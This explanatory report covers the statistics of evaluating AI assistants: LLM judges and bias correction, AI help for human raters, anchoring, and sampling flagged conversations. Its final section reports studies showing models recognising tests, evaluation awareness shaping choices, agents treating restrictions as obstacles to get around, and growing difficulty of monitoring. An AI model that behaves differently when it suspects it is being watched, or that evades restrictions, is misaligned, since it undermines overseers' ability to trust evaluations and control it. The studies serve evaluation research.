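The basic method also fails when earlier results influence which answers people judge. This influence is common on Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, because votes between close rivals provide more information than votes between mismatched models. Votes are scarce even on Arena. In October 2026, the top model in its mathematics ranking had an uncertainty range of 1st to 29th place.

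Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, simulated 10,000 votes between pairs drawn from ten models under four rules for choosing the pairs. They built 90% intervals for the difference in score between every two models. With ordinary prediction-powered inference, the least reliable interval contained the true difference 0% of the time under two rules, 17% under a third and 86% under the last, which chose pairs almost evenly. When the researchers gave more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs, the least reliable interval contained it 87–88% of the time under all four rules.

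The corrected method also made the votes more informative. With votes alone, choosing pairs at random identified the best model with statistical confidence in 38% of trials, and choosing pairs to help identify that model raised this to 52%. Adding the judge's predictions raised it further, to 74%. However, a reward model simulated the human votes in this test, and real voters may be less predictable.

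Sargent and colleagues also examined whether a good judge would let a site stop showing expensive models to voters. In a separate simulation, a judge that knew the true probability of each vote cut the cost of running the models by 53% at about the same precision, while a mediocre judge cut it by 14%. The site would still need to collect votes on every pair of models, because people's preferences vary even on the same prompt. The researchers prove that if the chance of showing a pair shrinks towards zero, estimates of how often each model wins can't keep improving at the normal rate.

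### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove a general limit on these savings. If the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the assistant's answers are, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many automated labels the developer adds. A task that needs 1,000 expert labels without automated labels would still need at least 500 with them.

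The proof first shows that no unbiased method based on these verdicts has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best λ. The gain is therefore at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), and the remaining step is to show that ρ² can't exceed one half.

To see why, suppose the assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge makes 10 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it fails all 10 bad answers and, by mistake, 10 good ones. The 80 answers it passes are then certain to be good, but each of the 20 it fails is equally likely to be good or bad. The remaining variance per answer is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge, so the human labels are worth 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 times as much. If the assistant and the judge both made fewer mistakes, this factor would come closer to 2 but never exceed it.

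A better judge raises the limit. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the assistant, the limit is 4. In the worked example, the judge is wrong on 13% of answers and the assistant on 22%, so the limit is about 3.4. The actual gain was only 1.5, because most judges' mistakes don't fall in the pattern that would give the largest gain.

The limit matters most to developers of the strongest models, who may have no better model to use as a judge. They can still cut the number of expert labels they need by up to half, but not from 1,000 to 50. In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the factor for yes-or-no verdicts exceeded 2 only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Those models are obsolete, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

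Developers can sometimes avoid this limit, because it depends on how well the judge checks answers compared with how well the assistant produces them, and checking is sometimes much easier. For example, a judge given the prescribing information for lisinopril may reliably catch a mistake about ibuprofen that a stronger model makes from memory. A specially trained judge can also be more accurate than the assistant at a narrow task. Developers who deploy a smaller, cheaper assistant can use a stronger model to judge it.

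### Telemetry as the cheap label

The cheap label in the formula doesn't have to come from an LLM. Dorner and colleagues note that their results also apply when crowd raters' labels stand in for experts'. Telemetry can also serve as the cheap label, for example a record of whether the user rephrased the question. The signal doesn't have to use the same scale as the experts' labels. It can even be negatively correlated with quality, as rephrasing probably is, because λ can be negative.

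Suppose experts would pass 78% of answers, and users rephrase their question after 35% of the bad answers and 15% of the good ones. Then ρ² is only about 0.04. With 10,000 logged answers, 400 expert labels would give about the same precision as 418 without the rephrasing data. The gain is small, but the data cost almost nothing. GLIDE can also combine several cheap labels and weight each one separately, so a developer could use rephrasing alongside an LLM judge.

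The label being corrected must exist for every answer. Thumbs ratings alone don't meet this requirement because most users never vote. The developer can instead record whether each answer received a thumbs-down, counting answers without a vote as "no".

The human-labelled sample must also be random. Suppose experts label only answers with a thumbs-down and pass 40% of them, while the judge passes 70% of the same answers. Subtracting that 30-point difference from the judge's overall pass rate of 86% would give 56%, although the true rate is 78%. If experts may read conversations only from users who agreed to share them, the estimate strictly applies only to those users.

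### Errors that remain after correction

The corrected figure estimates the result of having experts label every answer. If experts wrongly pass the ibuprofen reply and similar mistakes, which make up 5% of answers, the estimate will be 5 points too high. The confidence interval won't reflect this error. If the judge correctly fails those answers, the correction will cancel out its better verdicts. When experts disagree, the developer has to decide whose verdict the estimate represents, which Merad and colleagues leave for future work.

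They say the assumption that developers most often violate is that the labelled sample matches the full set, typically because the labels are older. Suppose a new version of the assistant makes subtler mistakes. Its true pass rate has fallen to 60%, and the judge now catches only 30% of bad answers instead of 54.5%. The judge passes 85.7% of answers, almost the same as before. With last month's 400 labels, prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 and the error-rate correction would both give about 79%, so developers would need new human labels to detect the decline.

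An accurate average is also not enough when rare failures matter. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none. Nor does a correct pass rate show which answers are bad. In the worked example, the developer knows that about 21% of the 10,000 answers are bad, but the judge marked only 14% as bad, and some of those are good.

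## Giving human raters AI help without biasing their judgement

Statistical correction works only if the judge's verdicts don't influence the experts who label the sample. But careful labelling is slow, so developers often want to give raters AI help. One way is to have the AI label some answers and people label the rest. Another is to show raters the AI's work, such as its verdict or the sources it found, and let them decide. Raters who see this work may notice more, or they may repeat the AI's mistakes.

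### Sending the uncertain cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both methods at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's assistant, was factually accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had voted on each sentence to set its reference label.

The researchers trained an AI fact-checker to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

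The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Crowd raters without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, still below the AI.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the human majority scored 71.3% and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised total accuracy to 89.3%. The counts here follow from the published percentages:

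| AI's confidence | Sentences | Correct with AI alone | Correct with cases divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 (AI) |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 169 | 200 (people) |
| Total | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

The gain is the share of cases sent to people times their accuracy advantage on those cases: 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points. People can therefore improve the result even when they are less accurate overall.

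The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which slightly inflates the result. Dividing the cases also left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected, because about 125 of its 236 mistakes were in sentences where its confidence was above the threshold and no person's vote could change the label. For example, if an AI wrongly rated ibuprofen as safe with lisinopril and its confidence was above the threshold, no pharmacist would review that answer.

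### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then gave nine groups of raters different kinds of AI help, while a tenth group worked without any. These are the results for individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
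| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. It shows strong over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. Showing the overall verdict with a confidence score, but no reasoning, also made raters significantly worse at judging the cases the AI got wrong. All the raters with AI help had read warnings that it could be misleading. In a separate test, a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance either.

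Search results and quotations were the only kind of help that improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. One likely reason is that a quotation can be useful even if the AI misread it. Search results without selected quotations made little difference. A "debate" in which raters saw one AI argument for each verdict also made little difference, possibly because it gave them so much to read.

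The evidence that quotations help overall (p = 0.023) is much weaker than the evidence that raters over-rely on reasoning and verdicts (p < 0.001). With nine kinds of help to compare, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as the one for quotations about one time in five.

To get enough ratings for majority votes, the researchers repeated the test of search results and quotations with more people. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised total accuracy from 89.3% in the first round to 91.3%. But people who had taken part before could join this round, so some of the gain may come from practice.

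A third round supports this explanation. Individual raters without help now scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the low-confidence sentences they scored 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing all the help, including verdicts and confidence scores, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. Dividing the cases still worked, giving a total accuracy of 90.3% with unassisted majority votes and 90.5% with votes from raters who saw quotations. So the lasting gain came mainly from dividing the cases and from better raters. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep adapting the help as raters improve.

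### When raters adopt the model's labels

A fact-checker can look for evidence against a suggestion, but this is harder when several labels are plausible. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd raters tag quotations from community conversations. The main test used 200 quotations about health and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible tags and five raters per quotation. Some raters worked alone. Others saw tags from GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list labelled as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

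The suggestions didn't save time. Raters took 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the assisted raters also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted raters felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unassisted raters.

Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, at least three of the five raters chose 40% of the tags it had proposed. With the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Anchoring could also change what a reader would conclude about the community. For example, the tag for people who based vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 quotations without suggestions and 19 with them.

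The researchers then measured GPT-4's performance against both sets of human labels, using the F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's tags that match the reference labels, with recall, the share of reference labels that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against labels from unassisted raters and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions as a list. For the tag "Health Education & Support", it rose from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's tags were the same in both calculations, so the increases came from the change in reference labels.

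For example, suppose a model applies a tag to 20 quotations and people apply it to 10, with 6 in common. Precision is 6/20 = 0.30, recall is 6/10 = 0.60 and F1 is 0.40. If the people then see the model's suggestions and accept 10 more, they will have tagged 20 quotations, 16 of them in common with the model, and precision, recall and F1 will all be 0.80.

The assisted labels might be better, since a suggestion can remind a rater of something they missed. But the score can't show this, because the model's suggestions influenced the labels it is scored against. Scoring a model against labels made with a different model's help may not solve the problem, because GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people. Schroeder and colleagues tested crowd raters on a deliberately ambiguous task, and experts may be harder to sway.

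Anchoring also undermines the statistical methods that rely on human labels. In the worked example of prediction-powered inference, the judge was 7 points more lenient than the experts, and the corrected estimate was 79%. Suppose the experts had seen the judge's verdicts and adopted them in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The measured gap would shrink from 7 points to 3.5, and the estimate would rise to 82.5%. The 95% interval would narrow to 79.9–85.1% and no longer include 79%. Tests of whether a model can replace an annotator would become easier to pass for the same reason. Agreement among raters would also rise because they had all seen the same suggestions, as *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) warns.

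### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

An earlier project at OpenAI gave raters criticism of an answer instead of a label. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code, and CriticGPT caught more of them than other contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

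The researchers also gave contractors a draft critique from CriticGPT to edit. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The contractors mainly helped by removing mistakes, so the edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the model's. They often deleted comments but added new ones less often, which suggests that a draft does little to prompt people to look for problems it missed.

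CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of answers rated flawless. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some raters may have accepted its criticism too readily. McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models can introduce consistent new biases into labels.

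CriticGPT is now obsolete, but many other experiments have had similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

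When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and an AI with 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions reached 90%. In the same set-up with fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This would explain why Jain and colleagues' raters could improve the results on the low-confidence sentences, where they were better than the AI.

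The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI tended to have better results, which is consistent with the DeepMind study. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

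### Errors that differ, and a way to find them

Two quantities determine how much people can add to an AI's verdicts. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of cases where people are right and the AI is wrong the opportunity, and the share where people are wrong and the AI is right the risk. Suppose a developer sends people a fraction t of the opportunity cases and a fraction f of the risk cases. The change in accuracy compared with the AI alone is then:

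gain = t × opportunity − f × risk

Cases where people and the AI are both right or both wrong don't affect the result. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the opportunity is zero and dividing the cases between them can't help.

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowd raters on 3,957 questions, including whether a model was being deceptive and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, and the majority of three unassisted raters was right 62.5% of the time. The raters were right and Claude wrong on 12.7% of questions (the opportunity), and the reverse was true on 15.5% (the risk). Always choosing the correct answer when the two differed would therefore raise accuracy to 78.0%. To improve on Claude alone, a developer has to send people a share of the opportunity cases that is more than 15.5/12.7 ≈ 1.2 times the share of risk cases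 they are sent.

Combining human and AI judgements is much less likely to improve accuracy when the AI is far ahead. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. Only the human majority was right in 8.9% of cases, which implies that only the AI was right in about 28%. To improve on the AI alone, the human answer therefore has to be chosen at more than three times the rate in the first group as in the second. The best division of cases between humans and the AI raised accuracy by 0.4 points, or about four of the 952 test questions, which is too few to distinguish from luck.

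Developers usually try to use the AI's confidence to find the opportunity cases. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so a calibrated AI that gives 100 answers with 80% confidence should be right on about 80 of them. Calibration isn't enough, because an AI that is right 65% of the time and always reports 65% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence can't help anyone choose which answers to check. Confidence has to be lower on the AI's mistakes, and people have to do better than the AI on the cases selected this way. Both were true in the DeepMind study, but in the deception tests by Xu and colleagues, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

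Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of human answers. The potential gain in accuracy was large, but the rules didn't reliably achieve it. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

A second AI model can't easily replace human raters, because the two models' errors were more closely correlated than people's errors were with a model's. The correlation was 0.60 between Claude Sonnet's errors and Gemini's, compared with about 0.41 between people's errors and a model's.

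### How help can use up the opportunity

AI help can also make people's errors more like the AI's. In one arrangement, Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, with a short reason for each and no confidence scores. In another, Gemini split the question into smaller questions and filled in the answers for which its confidence was high.

| Help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
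|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet's errors), 36.2% (Gemini's errors) |
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% (Sonnet's errors) |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% (Gemini's errors) |

Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, so the opportunity fell from 0.347 × 36.7% ≈ 12.7% to 0.347 × 20.6% ≈ 7.1%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because raters did better where Sonnet was right. With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the help had worked, although raters corrected fewer of the model's mistakes.

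The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. But the raters' choices suggest that they followed the model. In a test of lie detection, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who picked from the list chose the right one. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so its reasons may have persuaded them even without a ranking.

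Xu and colleagues got a slightly better result by showing raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on low-confidence questions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, although the second figure could easily be due to chance. They also tried splitting questions into smaller ones, which failed completely on deception. For example, when asked to break down a conversation about gardening, the model wrote questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI was acting suspiciously, which steered raters away from the problem they needed to catch.

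### Judgement first, and an unassisted control sample

The safest order is for raters to see the evidence, record their own judgement and only then see the AI's verdict. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled what texts reveal about their writers, used this order to prevent anchoring. The model was still useful as a second check. For example, it flagged "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as suggesting a vegetarian writer, which the human annotators had overlooked. Developers who keep both the original and revised labels can measure the model against the originals and use the revised ones to correct individual answers.

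Disagreeing with the AI should also take no more effort than agreeing. In a randomised experiment, Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for companies' carbon dioxide emissions. Participants who had to enter the correct figure for every error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, as in the DeepMind study. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so a panel of enthusiasts may be a poor choice. A developer could let reviewers reject a suggestion with one click and ask someone else to supply the correction.

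These precautions don't guarantee that raters stay independent, so the developer also needs a control sample labelled without AI help. It can assign a random share of answers to raters who see no AI output and don't consult a chatbot of their own, then compare their labels with those of assisted raters. The sample should include answers on which the AI is confident, because if people review only the cases where the AI is unsure, they won't see its confident errors.

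The control sample has to be large enough to reveal a change. In the prediction-powered example, unassisted experts agreed with the judge on 87% of answers. If experts instead adopted the judge's verdict in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, agreement would rise to 93.5%. With 400 answers in each group, that difference is about three standard errors. With 100 answers in the control group, it is less than two, and the developer could mistake it for chance.

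Higher agreement alone doesn't show whether the help corrected the raters or misled them. The developer can test this by giving assisted and unassisted raters the same answers with planted mistakes, some of which the AI misses. If unassisted pharmacists catch 70 of 100 wrong answers that the AI has passed, and pharmacists who see its verdicts catch only 45, the verdicts are leading pharmacists to miss errors they would otherwise catch, even if the assisted group is more accurate overall. The developer should repeat the comparison as raters gain experience and whenever the AI changes, since help that benefits beginners can mislead the same people a few months later.

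## Using product data to choose what experts review

An expert who spends five minutes on each conversation can read about 100 in a working day, while a popular assistant may have millions. Product data can help the developer choose which ones to review.

The same data can improve offline tests. A pharmacist who writes test questions about ibuprofen will probably ask directly whether it is safe to take with lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A real user might mention "my blood pressure tablets" at the start of a long conversation about a holiday and ask about back pain 20 messages later. Test writers can use the logs to find cases like this, which are easy to overlook.

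Telemetry also shows how common each kind of use is. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of coding questions and 70% of medical questions well. It would score 82.5% on a test set with equal numbers of both. If nine in ten real questions are about code and the rest are medical, users get a good answer 92.5% of the time. The developer needs this second figure to know what most users experience, but should still report the medical score separately, because medical mistakes can do more harm.

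### From a flagged conversation to a permanent test

Developers flag a conversation when something in it suggests a failure, such as a thumbs-down, a complaint or a failing verdict from an LLM judge. Suppose a user writes, "My pharmacist says I can't take this with lisinopril." The developer could then take these steps:

1. A program recognises the message as a complaint and puts the conversation in a queue for review.
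2. A pharmacist reads the whole conversation and checks whether the user is right.
3. An engineer looks for the cause. The assistant may not know about the interaction, or it may have lost track of a drug that the user mentioned earlier. These faults need different fixes.
4. The team searches for similar conversations, including ones without a flag, to see how far the problem extends.
5. The pharmacist turns the conversation into a test. The prompt ends just before the faulty reply, and a new reply passes if it warns about the interaction. The pharmacist also adds versions with other drugs, some of them safe to combine, so that a model can't pass by warning about everything.
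6. The developer confirms that the current model fails the test, then runs it on every later candidate.

OpenAI did something similar after a new model for long tasks caused incidents inside the company. It paused internal use, built tests from the failures it had observed and found that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It also rebuilt its monitoring, which may account for some of the improvement.

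Once a failure becomes a test, developers start working to pass it, and the score can improve faster than the assistant does. *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) describes Adobe's solution, which is to keep two sets of real conversations that experts have labelled. Any team can use the development set while building a feature. Teams use the smaller held-out set only for the final check before a launch. Adobe adds recent conversations to both sets every quarter, so scores stay comparable for a few months but the tests still follow changes in what customers ask.

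Before a launch, a team can run the stored questions through the new version and have a program find the answers that changed, so that experts can concentrate on those. If 15 of 100 answers change, experts can skip the other 85, whose labels still apply. When the feature goes live, the new labels become the baseline for the next comparison. A held-out set still loses some value with use, because the team learns a little about its contents from every decision to launch or reject a version.

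As Adobe's assistant gained users, the company needed more people to label its conversations, and the three severity levels from its earlier work proved too subjective for them. Whether a wrong answer "looks right" depends on whether the user is a novice or an expert. The team therefore replaced the single judgement with a series of narrower questions and uses a decision tree to turn the responses into a severity level. Experts settle disagreements. The team aims to keep Severity 0 errors, the wrong answers that look right, below 5%.

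Users rarely notice errors of that kind, so Adobe has its own experts try to make the assistant fail on complex questions, with a leaderboard to encourage them. The experts' comments also help identify the cause of a failure, such as a gap in the product's documentation.

### Reactions in developers' messages

Thumbs ratings produce too few flags to show the range of an assistant's failures. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) looked for more flags in the messages that Google software developers sent to Cider Chat, a coding assistant in the company's internal editor. They randomly chose 372 developers who had made more than 10 requests over nine weeks. Their roughly 6,300 conversations contained about 36,000 user messages.

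Gemini 1.5 Flash, an LLM, rated the tone of every user message that followed a reply on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. It often mistook pasted error messages for annoyance. The researchers corrected this by using an LLM to pick out the words the user had written and rating only those.

About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% were positive. Users had pressed a thumbs button for only 0.6%, so the method found about 13 times as many reactions (roughly 2,900 instead of 200), though some of these were misreadings. Two of the researchers labelled 150 messages by hand, and the automated rating matched theirs in 75% of cases. Agreement was highest for negative messages (85%) and lowest for positive ones (69%). The 75% isn't the accuracy across all messages, because the sample had 50 messages from each category, while about nine in ten of the messages rated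 in the study were neutral.

The method also can't cover the one-third of conversations in which the user wrote only once. Nam and colleagues point out that tone doesn't show whether an answer was correct. Tone was also only weakly related to whether people kept using the product, with a correlation of 0.15 between a person's average tone in one four-week period and their return in the next.

The researchers therefore recommend using the ratings as a filter to find conversations worth studying, not as a complete measure of satisfaction. A few misreadings then waste only some of the reviewers' time.

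### Flags find failures, random samples count them

Reviewing flagged conversations can give a very misleading idea of how often an assistant fails. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 conversations in a week and a program flags 2% of them. The assistant failed in 30% of the flagged conversations and 3% of the others. The developer doesn't know this and asks experts to review 500 conversations from each group:

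| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures | 600 | 2,940 | 3,540 (3.5%) |
| Conversations reviewed | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Failures found | 150 | 15 | 165 (16.5%) |

The flags help reviewers find failures much faster. Reviewers find a failure in about one in three flagged conversations, compared with one in 33 of the others. But only 600 of the 3,540 failures, or 17%, are in flagged conversations, because so few conversations are flagged. The other 83% may include kinds of failure that never lead to a complaint.

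Pooling the two samples gives a failure rate of 16.5%, almost five times the true rate, because half of the sample comes from 2% of the conversations. The developer can correct this by weighting each group's rate by its share of all conversations:

estimated failure rate = 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 3% = 0.6% + 2.94% ≈ 3.5%

Each flagged conversation in the sample represents 4 real ones, and each unflagged conversation represents 196. The 150 failures among the flagged conversations therefore represent 600 failures, and the 15 among the unflagged ones represent 2,940.

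Weighting makes the estimate right on average, but the estimate depends heavily on those 15 failures. If the experts had found 20, it would be 4.5%. The 95% interval runs from about 2.1% to 5.0%. A plain random sample of 1,000 conversations would give a narrower interval, from about 2.4% to 4.7%, but would contain only about 35 failures for the team to learn from, instead of 165. If measurement were the only goal, the team would do best to assign about 50 of the 1,000 reviews to flagged conversations.

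Flagged conversations are therefore best for discovering failures, but a random sample is better for measuring how often they occur. A developer who wants to do both can divide the reviewers' time between them, but has to record how each conversation entered the sample in order to calculate the weights later. The number of flags is also a poor measure of progress, because it rises when the developer adds phrases to the complaint detector, even if the assistant fails as often as before.

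Random samples can also waste labels, for example by including dozens of nearly identical questions. Maharaj and colleagues reduced this waste with a coreset, a small weighted selection that represents the whole collection. A language model converts each question and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. An algorithm picks a fixed number of conversations and weights them so that the weighted sum of their embeddings is as close as possible to the sum for all the conversations. If severity is roughly a linear function of the embeddings, the weighted sum of the severity labels will also be close to the total from labelling every conversation.

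In a test on conversations that Adobe had already labelled, 100 conversations chosen this way gave as accurate an estimate as 125 random ones, and 450 were as good as 640. Reviewing 20–30% fewer conversations saved about a day of an expert's work. But because an algorithm selects the conversations instead of chance, the estimate isn't guaranteed to be right on average. An answer with one wrong figure may have almost the same embedding as a correct answer, so the algorithm can't ensure that the sample contains the right share of such errors. Reviewing an occasional random sample would show whether this makes the estimate less accurate.

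### Rare and sensitive conversations at OpenAI

Flags and random samples both work poorly when the relevant conversations are extremely rare. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At a rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing no relevant message.

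The developer therefore has to search with an automated detector, but most of the messages the detector flags may be false alarms. Among a million messages, about 100 would show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90 of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. Estimating the rate by counting flags would give 0.11%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.01%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and warns that small differences in method can change its figures significantly.

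More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI to improve the model's responses. They wrote ideal answers, analysed the model's answers and rated their safety. OpenAI then measured the updated GPT-5 in three ways:

| Subject | Reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, according to experts | Share of responses that passed the automated test, before and after the update | Estimated reduction in undesired responses in live use |
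|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 39% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 42% | 50% → 97% | About 80% |

The experts' figures come from more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. Experts agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, and some of that agreement would have happened by chance. The experts' column uses an older model, GPT-4o, as its baseline, while the other two columns compare the October version of GPT-5 with the August one.

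The automated test shows the largest improvement. For psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction, compared with a 65% reduction in live use. One reason may be how OpenAI chose the prompts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses, and used LLMs to grade the answers.

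A test like this can favour a new model. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of prompts the first model always fails, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally good. The test is still a sensible way to check whether the developer has fixed known failures. OpenAI says the error rates don't represent average use, as with any sample of flagged conversations.

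The developer also needs to keep its older tests, because a fix can have side effects. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, the updated model's accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%.

### Models that suspect a test

Real conversations have become more valuable as models have become better at recognising artificial ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that prompts written for a test can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the result may not reflect how it behaves in real use.

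The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The harder it is to catch misbehaviour during use, the more developers depend on tests beforehand. A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently, but in Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal workings, a judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

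In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, contrary to the natural guess that models behave better when they think someone is checking.

Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. An agent might, for example, mistake a restriction for an obstacle it is supposed to get around. A developer therefore can't assume that test scores are always too high or always too low.

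One way to avoid the problem is to replay real conversations with the candidate model, as OpenAI does before some releases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9–100% of those from six groups of traditional tests. It often identified the traditional tests by their exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called "solution.py". In some of the real conversations it classified as tests, users were informally testing the model.

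These figures measure what a model can detect when asked. Models mention suspecting a test much less often in their own reasoning. GPT-5.2 stated that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. It did so in 26.8% of tests designed to provoke scheming (secretly working against its developers' intentions).

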